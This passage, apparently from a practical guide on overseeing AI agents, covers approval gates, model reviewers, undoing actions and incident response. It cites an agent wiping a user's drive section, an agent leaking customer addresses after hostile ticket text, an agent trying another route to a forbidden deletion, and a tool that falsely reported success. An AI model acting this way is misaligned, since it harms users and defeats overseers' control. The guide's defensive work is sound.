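Sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) defined five classes of action, from those that need no recovery to those whose consequences can't be bounded or reversed, and applied them to recorded runs of agents from two benchmarks. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 for a rule that asked before every change. In the 29 attack runs where they could identify a harmful action,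 their system would have paused it in all 29 and the simpler rule in 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a web page request as a possible leak, which a simple division between reading and writing misses.

Assigning tools to these classes also takes judgment. Sufi, one of the two developers, reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with an AI's help and agreed with 75. Most of the changes moved the tool to a less recoverable class. The shop should expect its staff to disagree about whether a wrong refund or a mistaken promise to a customer counts as reversible.

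Asking the user to approve a whole plan, instead of each step, also reduces interruptions. Wang, Li and Tian cite systems that do this with an abstract plan. This works best if software prevents the agent from departing from the plan. If the agent can add steps after reading new text, the user has approved only the original plan.

Software that learns from past approvals may misread them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. Under Yan's more cautious proposal, the software could suggest a rule after several approvals for the same recipient, but the rule would cover only that recipient and the user would have to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent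 that is forbidden to delete a folder with one command might try another.

### A second model or fixed rules

A second model can take over some of the reviewing. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants and let eight of the 11 required ones through. The participants then approved 46% of the overreaching actions. They were the weak point, although the model was tested on only one scripted day with no attacker.

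How well a model reviews an agent's requests depends heavily on the information it receives. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models as approvers. The models caught 30% of the bad requests when they judged from the agent's own description, and 98% when they judged from the actual details of the call. With those details, however, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

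Fixed rules are better for limits that the shop can state exactly, such as the maximum refund or the permitted account. A model is better at detecting a promise of a free laptop in wording the rules don't cover. But the same hostile text can mislead both the model and the agent, so the shop shouldn't let the model allow anything a rule forbids. The shop can sensibly let it send additional cases to a person.

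### Undoing an action

An action can be undone only if the information needed to reverse it has been preserved. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire section of a user's drive while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Under soft deletion, the system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period, such as 30 days. The agent must not be able to purge this data or shorten the period, because a single bad run could then delete data permanently. Soft deletion takes storage space and keeps personal data for longer, which a company has to reconcile with customers' requests for erasure.

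Backups protect against mistakes that soft deletion doesn't cover, such as overwriting a thousand records with wrong values. They belong in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't get, since one request at PocketOS made the customer lose access to both the database and its ordinary backups. Someone also has to try restoring them, because a backup job can run for months without producing a usable copy.

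Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The person or program responsible can write that state back without help from anyone else.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If the shop's agent edits an internal document and the document store keeps old versions, the edit can be stopped, revoked and undone, but an email to a customer can never be undone.

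Restoring an old copy can erase work done after it was saved. Suppose the agent spoils a paragraph of the returns policy at 9:00 and an employee adds a section on holidays at 11:00. Restoring the 8:59 version removes both changes. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with text files and with a database table, where undoing the agent's work erased a row someone had added later. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when the edits overlapped, their procedure left the conflict for someone to resolve.

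If the shop can't undo an action exactly, it can compensate for it. Database designers have used the Saga pattern since 1987. Each step in a long process has a compensating step, and after a failure the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes recent agent systems that have adopted this pattern. For a wrongly approved replacement, the shop might recall the parcel, restore the stock count and then write to the customer, who will still have received a confusing message. Each of these actions can also fail or do harm, so the agent needs limits on them too.

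### Records of attempts and effects

After an incident, the shop needs to know which of the agent's requests took effect. A log of the requests alone can't show this, because a gate may have blocked some and a service may have failed to complete others. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent ran it, the action and its destination, any approval or policy decision, and the result.

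| Action request | Decision | Result at the payment provider |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £20 to the account ending in 1881 | Allowed | Paid |
| Refund £20 to the account ending in 0999 | Denied | No request received |
| Refund £45 to the account ending in 2207 | Allowed | No reply before the time limit |

The last row is the hardest to handle, because the provider may have paid the £45 before the connection failed. If the agent tries again, the provider may pay the customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence. Here the shop can look up the refund at the provider, or repeat the request with the same idempotency key so that the provider doesn't pay again.

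The logged results of an action should come from the affected system, since a compromised tool can report success while doing something else, as postmark-mcp did. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Keeping every prompt and document would help an investigator but create another store of private data, so OpenAI suggests recording references and decisions, with as little of the content as possible.

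### Responding to an incident and rehearsing it

OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Suppose the shop discovers that its agent sent out customers' addresses because of hostile text in a ticket. An employee stops the agent and suspends its access to orders and email. The shop then checks whether other sessions or saved notes contain the same text, and whether any messages are still queued. It tells the affected customers, since it can't get the addresses back, and replaces the order lookup with one that returns only the current customer's records.

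OpenAI advises removing only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem, so that useful work can continue. That works if the shop knows which tool or credential is involved. If it doesn't, suspending the whole agent for an hour probably does less harm than guessing wrong. OpenAI would let software respond automatically only with limited measures that people have approved beforehand, and would leave serious or unclear cases to people.

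Companies should rehearse stopping an agent before they give it broad autonomy. OpenAI suggests practising with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The shop could put a harmless test instruction in a ticket, use invented customer records, and time how long the staff take to notice, decide and stop the agent. The drill should continue until someone has confirmed at the payment provider and the mail server that nothing further can go out.

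The measured times can then replace the guesses in the timing condition. If staff need 90 minutes to stop a bad refund on an ordinary weekday, a one-hour hold is too short.
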